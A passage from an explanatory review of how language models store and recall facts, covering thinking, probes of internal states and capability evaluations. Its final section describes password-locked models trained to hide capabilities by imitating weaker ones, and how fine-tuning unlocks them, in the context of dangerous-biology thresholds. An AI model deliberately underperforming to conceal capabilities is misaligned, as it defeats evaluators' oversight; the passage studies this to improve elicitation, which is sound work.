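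Scores for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, help to separate the effect of text length from that of having to follow links step by step. According to the blog Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's figures, the model's F1 on GraphWalks breadth-first search fell from 91.1% at 256,000 tokens to 79.4% at 1 million. It scored 97.5% at 1 million tokens on another GraphWalks task, which involves finding only the points that link directly to a given one. The text was about as long in both tasks, so most of the breadth-first search errors at that length seem to come from having to follow links step by step. These subsets differ from Google's, and the scores can't be compared with those in the table.

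The remaining loss depends on what the model has to do with the text. A question about the tenant's notice period resembles McKinnon's test, which a 2025 model already passed without an error. GraphWalks is closer to asking which clauses of a long contract depend on a definition that another clause changes. Gemini 4 Carbon makes few mistakes on it, but several other leading models still make many.

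Some of these models already have successors, which are harder to compare. OpenAI has released a newer Astra, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has no long-context test.

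## Recovering facts by thinking before answering

Thinking helps with a two-hop question by letting the model write down the bridge entity. Models also answer many more questions with no intermediate step correctly when they think first, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", even though a model that has stored the answer shouldn't need to work anything out.

### How much thinking recovers

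In the WikiProfile tests by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored but could not recall 11–12% of all the facts.

The table covers only stored facts. The last column is the share of failures without thinking that thinking fixed.

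| Model and type of fact or question | Recalled without thinking | Added by thinking | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, least viewed pages | 63.3% | 20.1 points | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, most viewed pages | 84.6% | 11.3 points | 73% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | 19 points | 73% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 points | 70% |

Thinking narrowed Gemini's gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. This is true when gains are measured in points, but weak recall also leaves more room for improvement. Thinking fixed a smaller share of Gemini's failures on rare facts than on popular ones, so the rare facts it fails to recall seem harder to recover. The share of failures fixed was not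 smaller for reverse questions than for direct ones.

These figures slightly overstate how well the models do with thinking turned on, because they count every fact that a model knew in either mode, including some that it got wrong with thinking on.

### Varied answers, inference or recall

To test whether thinking only makes a model's answers more varied, Calderon and colleagues estimated how many questions each model would answer correctly in at least one of eight attempts, at least two, and so on up to all eight. In six models trained to think, thinking raised the number at every level. More variety alone could not do this. It might lead a model that named the same wrong venue for Oasis in all eight attempts to name several venues and be right twice, but that would improve its chance of being right at least once without making it reliable.

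The three larger Gemma 3 models had no such training, and the researchers only prompted them to reason step by step. With this prompting, they answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently, as one would expect if their answers became more varied. GPT-4.1, which also relied on prompting, improved modestly on both measures. Prompting may therefore help less than training, although the model families also differ in other ways.

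A model might also infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. It could do this without having stored the answer, yet thinking recovered few of the facts that had failed the storage test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have stored. They acknowledge that a model missing one fact about Oasis may also lack the related facts it would need for inference. Facts that pass the storage test are probably also closer to passing the recall test before any thinking, which would widen the difference in recovery between them and the facts that fail it.

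Reverse questions make it hardest to tell whether a model recalled a fact or inferred it. When asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model can list Manchester bands and check where each one first played, as it could with multiple-choice options. This requires only links from bands to venues, so the narrower gap between direct and reverse questions when models think first is weak evidence that the weights contain a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

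### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked more closely at how thinking helps. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let a user turn thinking on or off without changing the weights. The questions came from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, which uses fixed wording for questions such as who wrote a book or whom someone is married to.

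Given up to 100 attempts per question, all three models answered more questions correctly with thinking on, and Qwen nearly doubled its score on SimpleQA Verified. So thinking brings out answers that a model almost never gives without it. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one fact, and the researchers found no evidence that thinking helped more with the complex ones, though that group was small.

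To isolate the effect of extra computation, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None, thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
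| Own thinking, only when it states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Own thinking, only when all its facts are correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Writing the sentence just once helped less, so the benefit doesn't come only from switching the model into thinking mode. The repeated text seems to work like the filler tokens in two-hop questions, but on SimpleQA Verified its benefit peaked around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

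On a single attempt, meaningless filler text produced roughly three-quarters of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA Verified, and a larger share on EntityQuestions. The comparison is approximate because the last three rows leave out a few questions. But over many attempts, no amount of filler matched real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

Gekhman and colleagues found that the thinking rarely contained step-by-step deductions. It tended to list possible answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for searching. They suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall, much as thinking of one concept can bring related ones to a person's mind, and they call this factual priming. To test it, they extracted the facts from each piece of thinking and removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They then gave the remaining facts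 to the model with thinking turned off.

This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking over many attempts, and did much better than meaningless text of the same length. When the list replaced the model's thinking, it worked even better and matched full thinking on EntityQuestions.

A list can still mention the right answer in some other connection, which would make the task more like multiple choice. The researchers therefore removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped much more than meaningless text. This is the best evidence that related facts help even when they don't mention the answer.

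In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered Jitari Malla without thinking, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also succeeded with thinking off when the researchers put that list in the prompt, after removing the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. When the prompt contained meaningless text instead of the list, it named the seventh king. The researchers present this as a classic case of priming, but the model could also use the list to count to the tenth king, which is closer to working out the answer.

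### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can invent facts while thinking and then rely on them. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from the model's thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

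Harder questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted accuracy in attempts with a wrong fact against accuracy in attempts without one, then fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, where 1 would suggest no effect. The effect of an invented fact therefore looks much smaller after accounting for difficulty. It could be smaller still, because some accuracies came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the accuracy without a wrong fact would flatten the line even if invented facts did no harm.

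The last two rows of the accuracy table come from a simulation in which the researchers kept only the better attempts. Avoiding wrong facts raised accuracy by about 3 points on both sets. But this required a search engine to check the facts, and a system with a search engine could usually look up the answer directly. The result is more useful as a guide to training, where developers could reward a model for recalling correct facts as it thinks.

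### Training models to recall

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to think. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Much of this training uses mathematics and code, which call for a different kind of thinking from remembering a fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a sign that models don't think as well as they could about factual questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised factual accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across four models that already thought before answering. It slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics in three of them.

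They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, on trivia questions without access to documents. The model made eight attempts at each question. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer response containing the answer earned half a point, and a badly formatted response lost a tenth of a point. Training favored attempts that scored above the average for that question. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a fixed set of the original model's successful attempts.

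| Test | Before training | Fixed set of successes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The model trained on TriviaQA's training questions, so its 9.9-point gain there may partly reflect practice with that style of question. The 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is better evidence of a general improvement in recall. The change on SimpleQA was not statistically significant, perhaps because a model this size has stored few of the obscure facts that benchmark covers.

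It is less clear that the model learned to search its memory. Its average thinking length on TriviaQA grew only from 94 tokens to 107 after training, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. Often the trained model reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away.

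Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions it had got wrong about facts that did not appear in a large sample of web text. They tested it on facts that were common in such text but that it had also got wrong in three attempts. The two sets covered different relations, so training could not have taught the model the test answers. Accuracy on the test rose from 0% to 10.1% with reinforcement learning, but only to 0.96% when the model trained directly on the correct answers.

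Generating new attempts throughout training seems to be important. Learning from the successful ones reached 9.6% accuracy on the test facts, compared with only 2.4% for training on a fixed set of the model's own successful attempts. These results suggest that training can improve access to stored facts, though a fact's frequency in web text is an indirect sign that a model has stored it. The model also still failed to recall about 90% of the test facts.

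*RING* (2026) describes a more explicit way to train recall. The model first memorizes a collection of documents, then learns to write out the relevant passage from its weights before answering. Part of its reward depends on how closely the title and text it writes match the correct passage.

### When more thinking stops helping

Some thinking can help a great deal even when more thinking doesn't help further. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on closed-book questions. For the SimpleQA results below, they instructed the models to answer only if they were sure.

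| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | Low effort | 41.4% | 14.9% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 10% |

GPT-5 more than doubled its accuracy and made fewer mistakes after an average of 477 tokens of thinking. Gemini also got more questions right, but mostly because it answered many more of them. Thinking led Qwen to decline most questions and did not increase the number it got right, which is consistent with a small model having stored few of the facts.

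Beyond this point, extra thinking rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers, because models attempted questions they had previously declined. GPT-OSS-20B first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honor in 2005, then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

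Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers that the model can't infer from anything else, and the weights contain *I* bits of information about the right one. However long the model thinks,

chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,024 possible answers and no information about the correct one in the weights, the formula implies that the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time. If the weights contain all 10 bits needed to identify the answer, the formula sets no minimum error rate. It therefore explains why thinking can't recover a missing fact, but not why models fail to recall some stored facts even after long thinking.

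### Deciding when to think

Thinking takes time and computing power, and most of this is wasted when a model answers simple factual questions. Thinking helped GPT-5 on only about 22% of the WikiProfile facts.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the same problem in human memory as a comparison of costs and benefits. A person should keep trying to remember something if

chance of recalling it × value of recalling it > expected cost of the search

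It is hard for a person to estimate their chance of recalling something because it depends on the strength of a memory they have not yet found. People partly solve this with a quick feeling of whether they know the answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) adapts this idea by asking a model for a similar judgement before it starts a problem and using it to help control how much the model thinks.

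Such judgements may be good enough to save effort but not to predict when thinking will succeed. In naming tests by Xia and colleagues, models' reports distinguished the words they had named from those they had missed, but did not reliably indicate which missed words they would recognize. If GPT-5 could perfectly identify which WikiProfile facts it would get wrong when answering directly, it would need to think about only 38% of the facts, and thinking would recover nearly three-fifths of those.

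### Looking the fact up instead

Search can supply a fact that a model hasn't stored or can't recall. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 difficult questions that require piecing together obscure information. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy did not improve even with nearly 20 times as much thinking, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. When a user asks directly about an obscure fact, search usually helps more than longer thinking.

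Search can also cause new failures. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on questions that had an answer but made models worse at declining those that didn't. Models, especially those designed for complex reasoning, also searched when it didn't help. Search results are added to the model's context, where long texts and near matches can still mislead it.

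A model also has to know what to search for. *PANINI-DR* (2026) notes that the documents needed to answer a complex question may not be obvious at the start, so the model must first break the question into suitable smaller ones. If it identifies the wrong person early, it can find accurate information about that person's wife, calculate her age correctly and still give the wrong answer. Recall can help by suggesting likely people, places and search terms.

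Calderon and colleagues argue that stored knowledge remains essential for speed, fluency and connecting information from different contexts. Making these connections is the hardest of the three to replace with search. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks for a week of recipes based on spinach and kale. These vegetables are rich in vitamin K, which can make the drug less effective. The request doesn't mention interactions, so unless the model recalls that diet can affect warfarin, nothing would prompt it to look this up.

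## Answers found in internal states but never given

Hints and thinking bring out a stored fact by changing the text the model processes. Researchers with access to the weights can also look for the fact in the model's internal states while it processes a question and a possible answer. Some have found correct answers there that the model almost never produces, even over many attempts.

### Training a probe to judge answers

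Suppose a model receives the question "Who is the author of *Emma*?" followed by the answer "Jane Austen". At each layer, the model's vector for the last token can hold information about the question and answer together. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a number of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the model's vector, and *w* and *b* are the probe's parameters. The researcher collects these vectors for many answers known to be right or wrong, then adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels. The model's weights stay fixed. After training, the probe can score answers to new questions.

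If the right answers used to train a probe come from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows anything about the subject rather than whether an answer is right. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by using 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the model on the same question at a high temperature. The model presumably knew the fact in both cases, so the probe had to tell the two answers apart. They trained a probe on every layer and kept the best one.

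### Knowledge as a ranking

*Inside-Out* measures knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers to a question:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

Suppose a question has two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones. That makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A method that scores the correct answer higher in five of them has a K of 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect knowledge requires a K of 1. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the researchers used only one wording to save computation.

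K doesn't directly measure whether the top answer is right. Ranking the answers right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right gives a K of only 3/6, while ranking them wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong gives 4/6, even though the top answer is wrong.

An internal method, such as a probe, scores answers using the model's internal states. An external method uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens. The researchers tried three external methods: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average K than every external one.

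In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
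| Model asked whether the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. The probe gave it a probability of only 47%, and "Volvo" only 8%, so it would have rejected both answers if used to judge each one alone. A crude rule that favors any answer sharing a word with the question would also have scored 8/8.

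### How much the models left unsaid

In the main study, researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, had another model mark them, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them.

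The probe gave a higher K than every external method for all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50).

The table compares this gap with accuracy on the questions.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gap in K | 14% | 48% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a single answer, most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
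| Accuracy when the probe chooses among the samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer always included | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
| Questions with at least one correct sample | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Choosing answers with the probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Including the reference answer among the choices would have raised it to 32.0%, a further gain of about 40% relative to the starting accuracy. This further gain is not achievable in practice because the model did not produce those answers.

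Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from using the probe to choose answers. A high K means that correct answers usually score higher than wrong ones, but choosing correctly requires a correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The gap in K is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a developer could recover.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck. The models produced no correct answer for 56% of questions, so the probe ranked the correct answer first in about one in six of those. A random ranking would do as well if each question had only five wrong candidates. Most questions presumably had more, but the Volvo question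 had four.

For about a fifth of the questions, the model produced a correct answer in at least one sample, but the probe ranked a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses. Even so, choosing better among the samples could in principle recover more than twice as many questions as getting the model to produce the correct answers missing from its samples.

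### Why more samples do not close the gap

If an answer has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an answer has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples have a 0.1% chance of including it, and a 50% chance requires nearly 700,000 samples. Later samples mostly repeat earlier ones. When Mistral answered questions about authors, the last 200 of its 1,000 samples increased the share of total probability covered by only 0.003.

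More samples also add new wrong answers, any of which might outrank the right one. If the right answer had a 95% chance of beating each wrong answer, independently of the others, it would beat all of them 36% of the time if there were 20 and 0.6% of the time if there were 100. Real comparisons are not independent, so the decline should be slower.

Thinking can overcome this limit because it changes the probabilities of the answers that follow. For errors that could be fixed by supplying the first token, Sok and colleagues sampled 16 attempts with thinking but no hint. At least one attempt was right for 77% of these errors in Llama 3.1 8B and 62% in the 70B version. In the Gemma 3 models, 16 direct answers, without thinking, did much worse than 16 with thinking. *Inside-Out* sampled only direct answers, so "never produced" applies only to answers given without thinking.

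Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in another paper titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined how a model can lose the right answer before it writes anything. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights on PopQA. In many failures, they could read the correct first token from the middle layers more strongly than the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question, but another token scored higher at the last layer. They raised the correct token's score to a level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, the correct token then ranked first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Reading the start of an answer from a model's layers therefore doesn't show that the model could have given the whole answer.

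### What else the probe could be using

A probe might learn facts from its own training examples. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and books in the test out of the training set. They also trained classifiers on the words of each question and answer, without the model's internal states. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these classifiers scored about 50%, no better than chance, while the probe scored 64%.

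This control makes memorization an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against a preference for plausible answers, because a simple word-based classifier may not detect that an answer repeats part of the question or that two names come from the same country. The model's states could contain these clues even if they don't contain the fact.

In other experiments, the wording of the answer did explain most of a probe's success. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), small models wrote conclusions to logical arguments. Ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are much easier to spot than any clue in a list of company names. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger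 control, which adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trains the probe to detect whether that word is accurate. A long answer can appear with either word, so its length alone no longer reveals the label.

Some probes also pick up how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal states after it had read only the question to predict whether it would answer correctly. Another model's states usually worked about as well, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal states added no more than about 3 percentage points to predictions based on features of the prompt.

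Difficulty alone can't produce a high K, because K compares answers to the same question. Ashuach and colleagues also found some evidence of information specific to each model. When only one of two models was right, a model's own states predicted its correctness about 5% better than the other model's states did. This held on all three sets of factual questions but not in mathematics, as one would expect if the extra information came from each model's memory.

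### Whether the outputs already contain the answer

A model's output probabilities can hold information that its answers do not show. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model said yes every time. But it gave "yes" a larger advantage over "no" when the conclusion was valid than when it was not. Requiring a larger advantage before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without a probe.

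They measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores above a random invalid one. In this model, the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than that of the output probabilities, but in a model with 8 billion weights it was only 0.008 higher. They conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

That conclusion doesn't transfer easily to *Inside-Out*. Moving the threshold for "yes" doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't change K. One of the paper's three external methods ranks answers by how strongly the model prefers "correct" to "incorrect", which is essentially the measure that Villuri and colleagues recommend. It was the best of the three throughout, but the probe still beat it. The logic task also supplies its premises in the prompt, so it tests reasoning more than memory.

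In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) pose a larger challenge. They tested 12 models on three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks, using a simple internal score based on the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. In all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than this score when it chose a lettered option, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. The internal score did better than the probability of the answer text in 34 of the 36.

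*Inside-Out* did not show a model all the candidate answers at once, and doing so in a lettered list might have narrowed the gap. Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a better internal method might find more knowledge. But a better external method might also find more, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than 40%.

On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Armstrong and colleagues found that the internal score beat the outputs in 11 of the 12 models. However, a version that used the answer without the question kept 96% of the accuracy, so much of this advantage seems to come from how true the answer sounds by itself.

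Internal states can still improve error detection when combined with a model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this combination on a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding internal states raised AUC by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 0.005 on another task, where detection from outputs alone was already almost perfect.

### Recognition with the answer supplied

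The probe can score "Volvo Buses" only after someone gives the model those words, so the test is closer to recognition than to recall. As with reverse questions in multiple choice, the model may need only the link from the supplied answer back to the question.

Ranking answers is a harder test of recognition than choosing from the usual four options, because the right answer has to beat every wrong answer that the model treats as plausible. Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking correctly is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact than judging separate statements correctly, since a model can know that one answer is wrong without knowing which is right. This seems fair, and a perfect ranking is reasonable evidence that the weights hold some link between question and answer. It doesn't show that the link is strong enough, or runs in the right direction, for the model to produce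 the answer.

During training, a model may go through a stage where it can recognize a fact but not yet recall it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models trained on invented facts were reliably better at verifying the facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to them. Some of the answers in *Inside-Out* may be partly learned in this sense. The paper calls them perfectly known when K is 1, but a ranking isn't enough to establish that.

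### Do internal states track truth or recall?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored associations, regardless of whether those lead to the truth. In their example, the association between Barack Obama and Chicago can lead a model to say correctly that Obama studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

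They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 facts and divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. The table shows how well each method separated the two kinds of error from correct answers in Llama, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

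| Method | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated errors, so a probe can look accurate overall while missing many of them. Training the model to decline questions also worked less well for associated errors. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors, compared with 82% for other errors after training on those.

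These results are strong evidence against using a probe as a general lie detector. They are weaker evidence against *Inside-Out*, where the probe scored several answers to one question and was trained on questions the model could answer. If it had just favored the strongest association, it should have ranked BMW first for the B58, as the output probabilities did. One example can't settle this, but researchers could by calculating K using only wrong answers strongly associated with the subject. Even in the study by Cheang and colleagues, 0.69 is well above chance, so the states held some information about correctness beyond the presence of an association.

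Researchers also disagree about how widely a single truth signal applies. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes trained on one task worked on another only when both tasks required similar skills. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on question answering and could filter out some false answers. Both findings are compatible with *Inside-Out* because it trained and tested its probe on the same four relations, so it did not need a universal signal.

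### Larger and newer models

Gekhman and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question instead of 1,000. The probe again gave a higher K for all four relations, with an average gap of 12.5%. The gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B and 57% for Gemma, both about a quarter of Qwen's size, so differences in training or design seem to matter more than size within this range.

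*Revealing economic facts* (2025) extends a related finding to language models with up to 70 billion weights, including one trained to reason. Simple linear models trained on the internal states often estimated less common economic statistics better than the language models did in their written answers. But an estimate can come from related information, such as how wealthy a region is, so this is weaker evidence that the language models had stored the exact figures.

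Other results suggest the gap may shrink as models improve. In the logic test, the probe's advantage nearly disappeared once models reached 8 billion weights, and the advantage on TruthfulQA vanished in Qwen2.5-14B. Neither test measured hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it. The *Inside-Out* experiment requires access to a model's internal states, so nobody outside the companies can run it on the leading commercial models.

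## What the gaps mean for capability evaluations

Most evaluators can't inspect the internal states of the leading models, so they judge them by their answers. A score on factual questions again depends on the share of facts the model stores (*s*), the share of those it recalls, counting any lucky guesses (*r*), and the share of the facts it has not stored that it gets right anyway (*g*):

score = *s* · *r* + (1 − *s*) · *g*

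When answers are hard to guess, *g* is close to zero and the score is roughly *s* times *r*. A model that stores 97% of the facts and recalls 70% of those scores 68%, the same as one that stores 70% and recalls 97% of those. But the first model gains far more from elicitation, which means trying to bring out what a model can do, such as by using other prompts, allowing more attempts or thinking, or training the model further.

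| Stored | Recalled | Score now | Half of recall failures fixed | All recall failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 70% | 68% | 82% | 97% |
| 70% | 97% | 68% | 69% | 70% |

Suppose the questions are about dangerous biology, and a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 80%. Neither model scores that high today, but the one in the first row would if someone halved its recall failures, which could happen after its release. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, reports that people have often brought out capabilities that nobody had noticed in a model, sometimes long after its release.

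*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. A failed test shows only that the prompts tried so far did not work. Since nobody can try every prompt, a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

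### Guessing, format and setup

A score can also be too high. WMDP-Bio is a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest of its four options gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random choice. Suppose a model scores 60% and recalls everything it has stored. It has stored 47% of the facts if the guessing rate *g* is 25%, but only 26% if *g* is 46%. To limit this problem, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately without showing the model the options.

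Memorized answers are what an evaluator wants to find in a test of factual knowledge, but in a test of a skill they raise *g*. For example, after researchers removed two-hop questions with shortcuts, models seemed to combine facts about a third as often.

Test conditions can matter as much as the model. Enabling thinking was enough to raise the share of WikiProfile facts that GPT-5 knew from 62% to over 80%. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, also writing for the institute, note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically but that other formats give a much more complete understanding.

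On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% in the standard one. These figures come from the test's organizers, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Someone who saw only the standard result might conclude that Astra could not solve almost a third of the test. But a high score in an adapted setup needs checking too, because the changes might remove an obstacle unrelated to reasoning, or they might solve part of the task for the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule about dictionaries applies to setups as well as prompts.

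### Unlocking capabilities by fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning brings out capabilities that prompts miss. To create models with known hidden capabilities, they trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. For coding, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer like one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore its full performance by fine-tuning it, without using the password.

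For tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But examples from a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest. An evaluator who wants to unlock dangerous knowledge may therefore need some examples of it.

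The quality of the examples also mattered. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often much worse than they could with the password. This is a problem if a model can do something that no available expert or other model can demonstrate. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because someone only has to judge the model's attempts, but the model must produce some good attempts to learn from. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and seldom found a correct solution.

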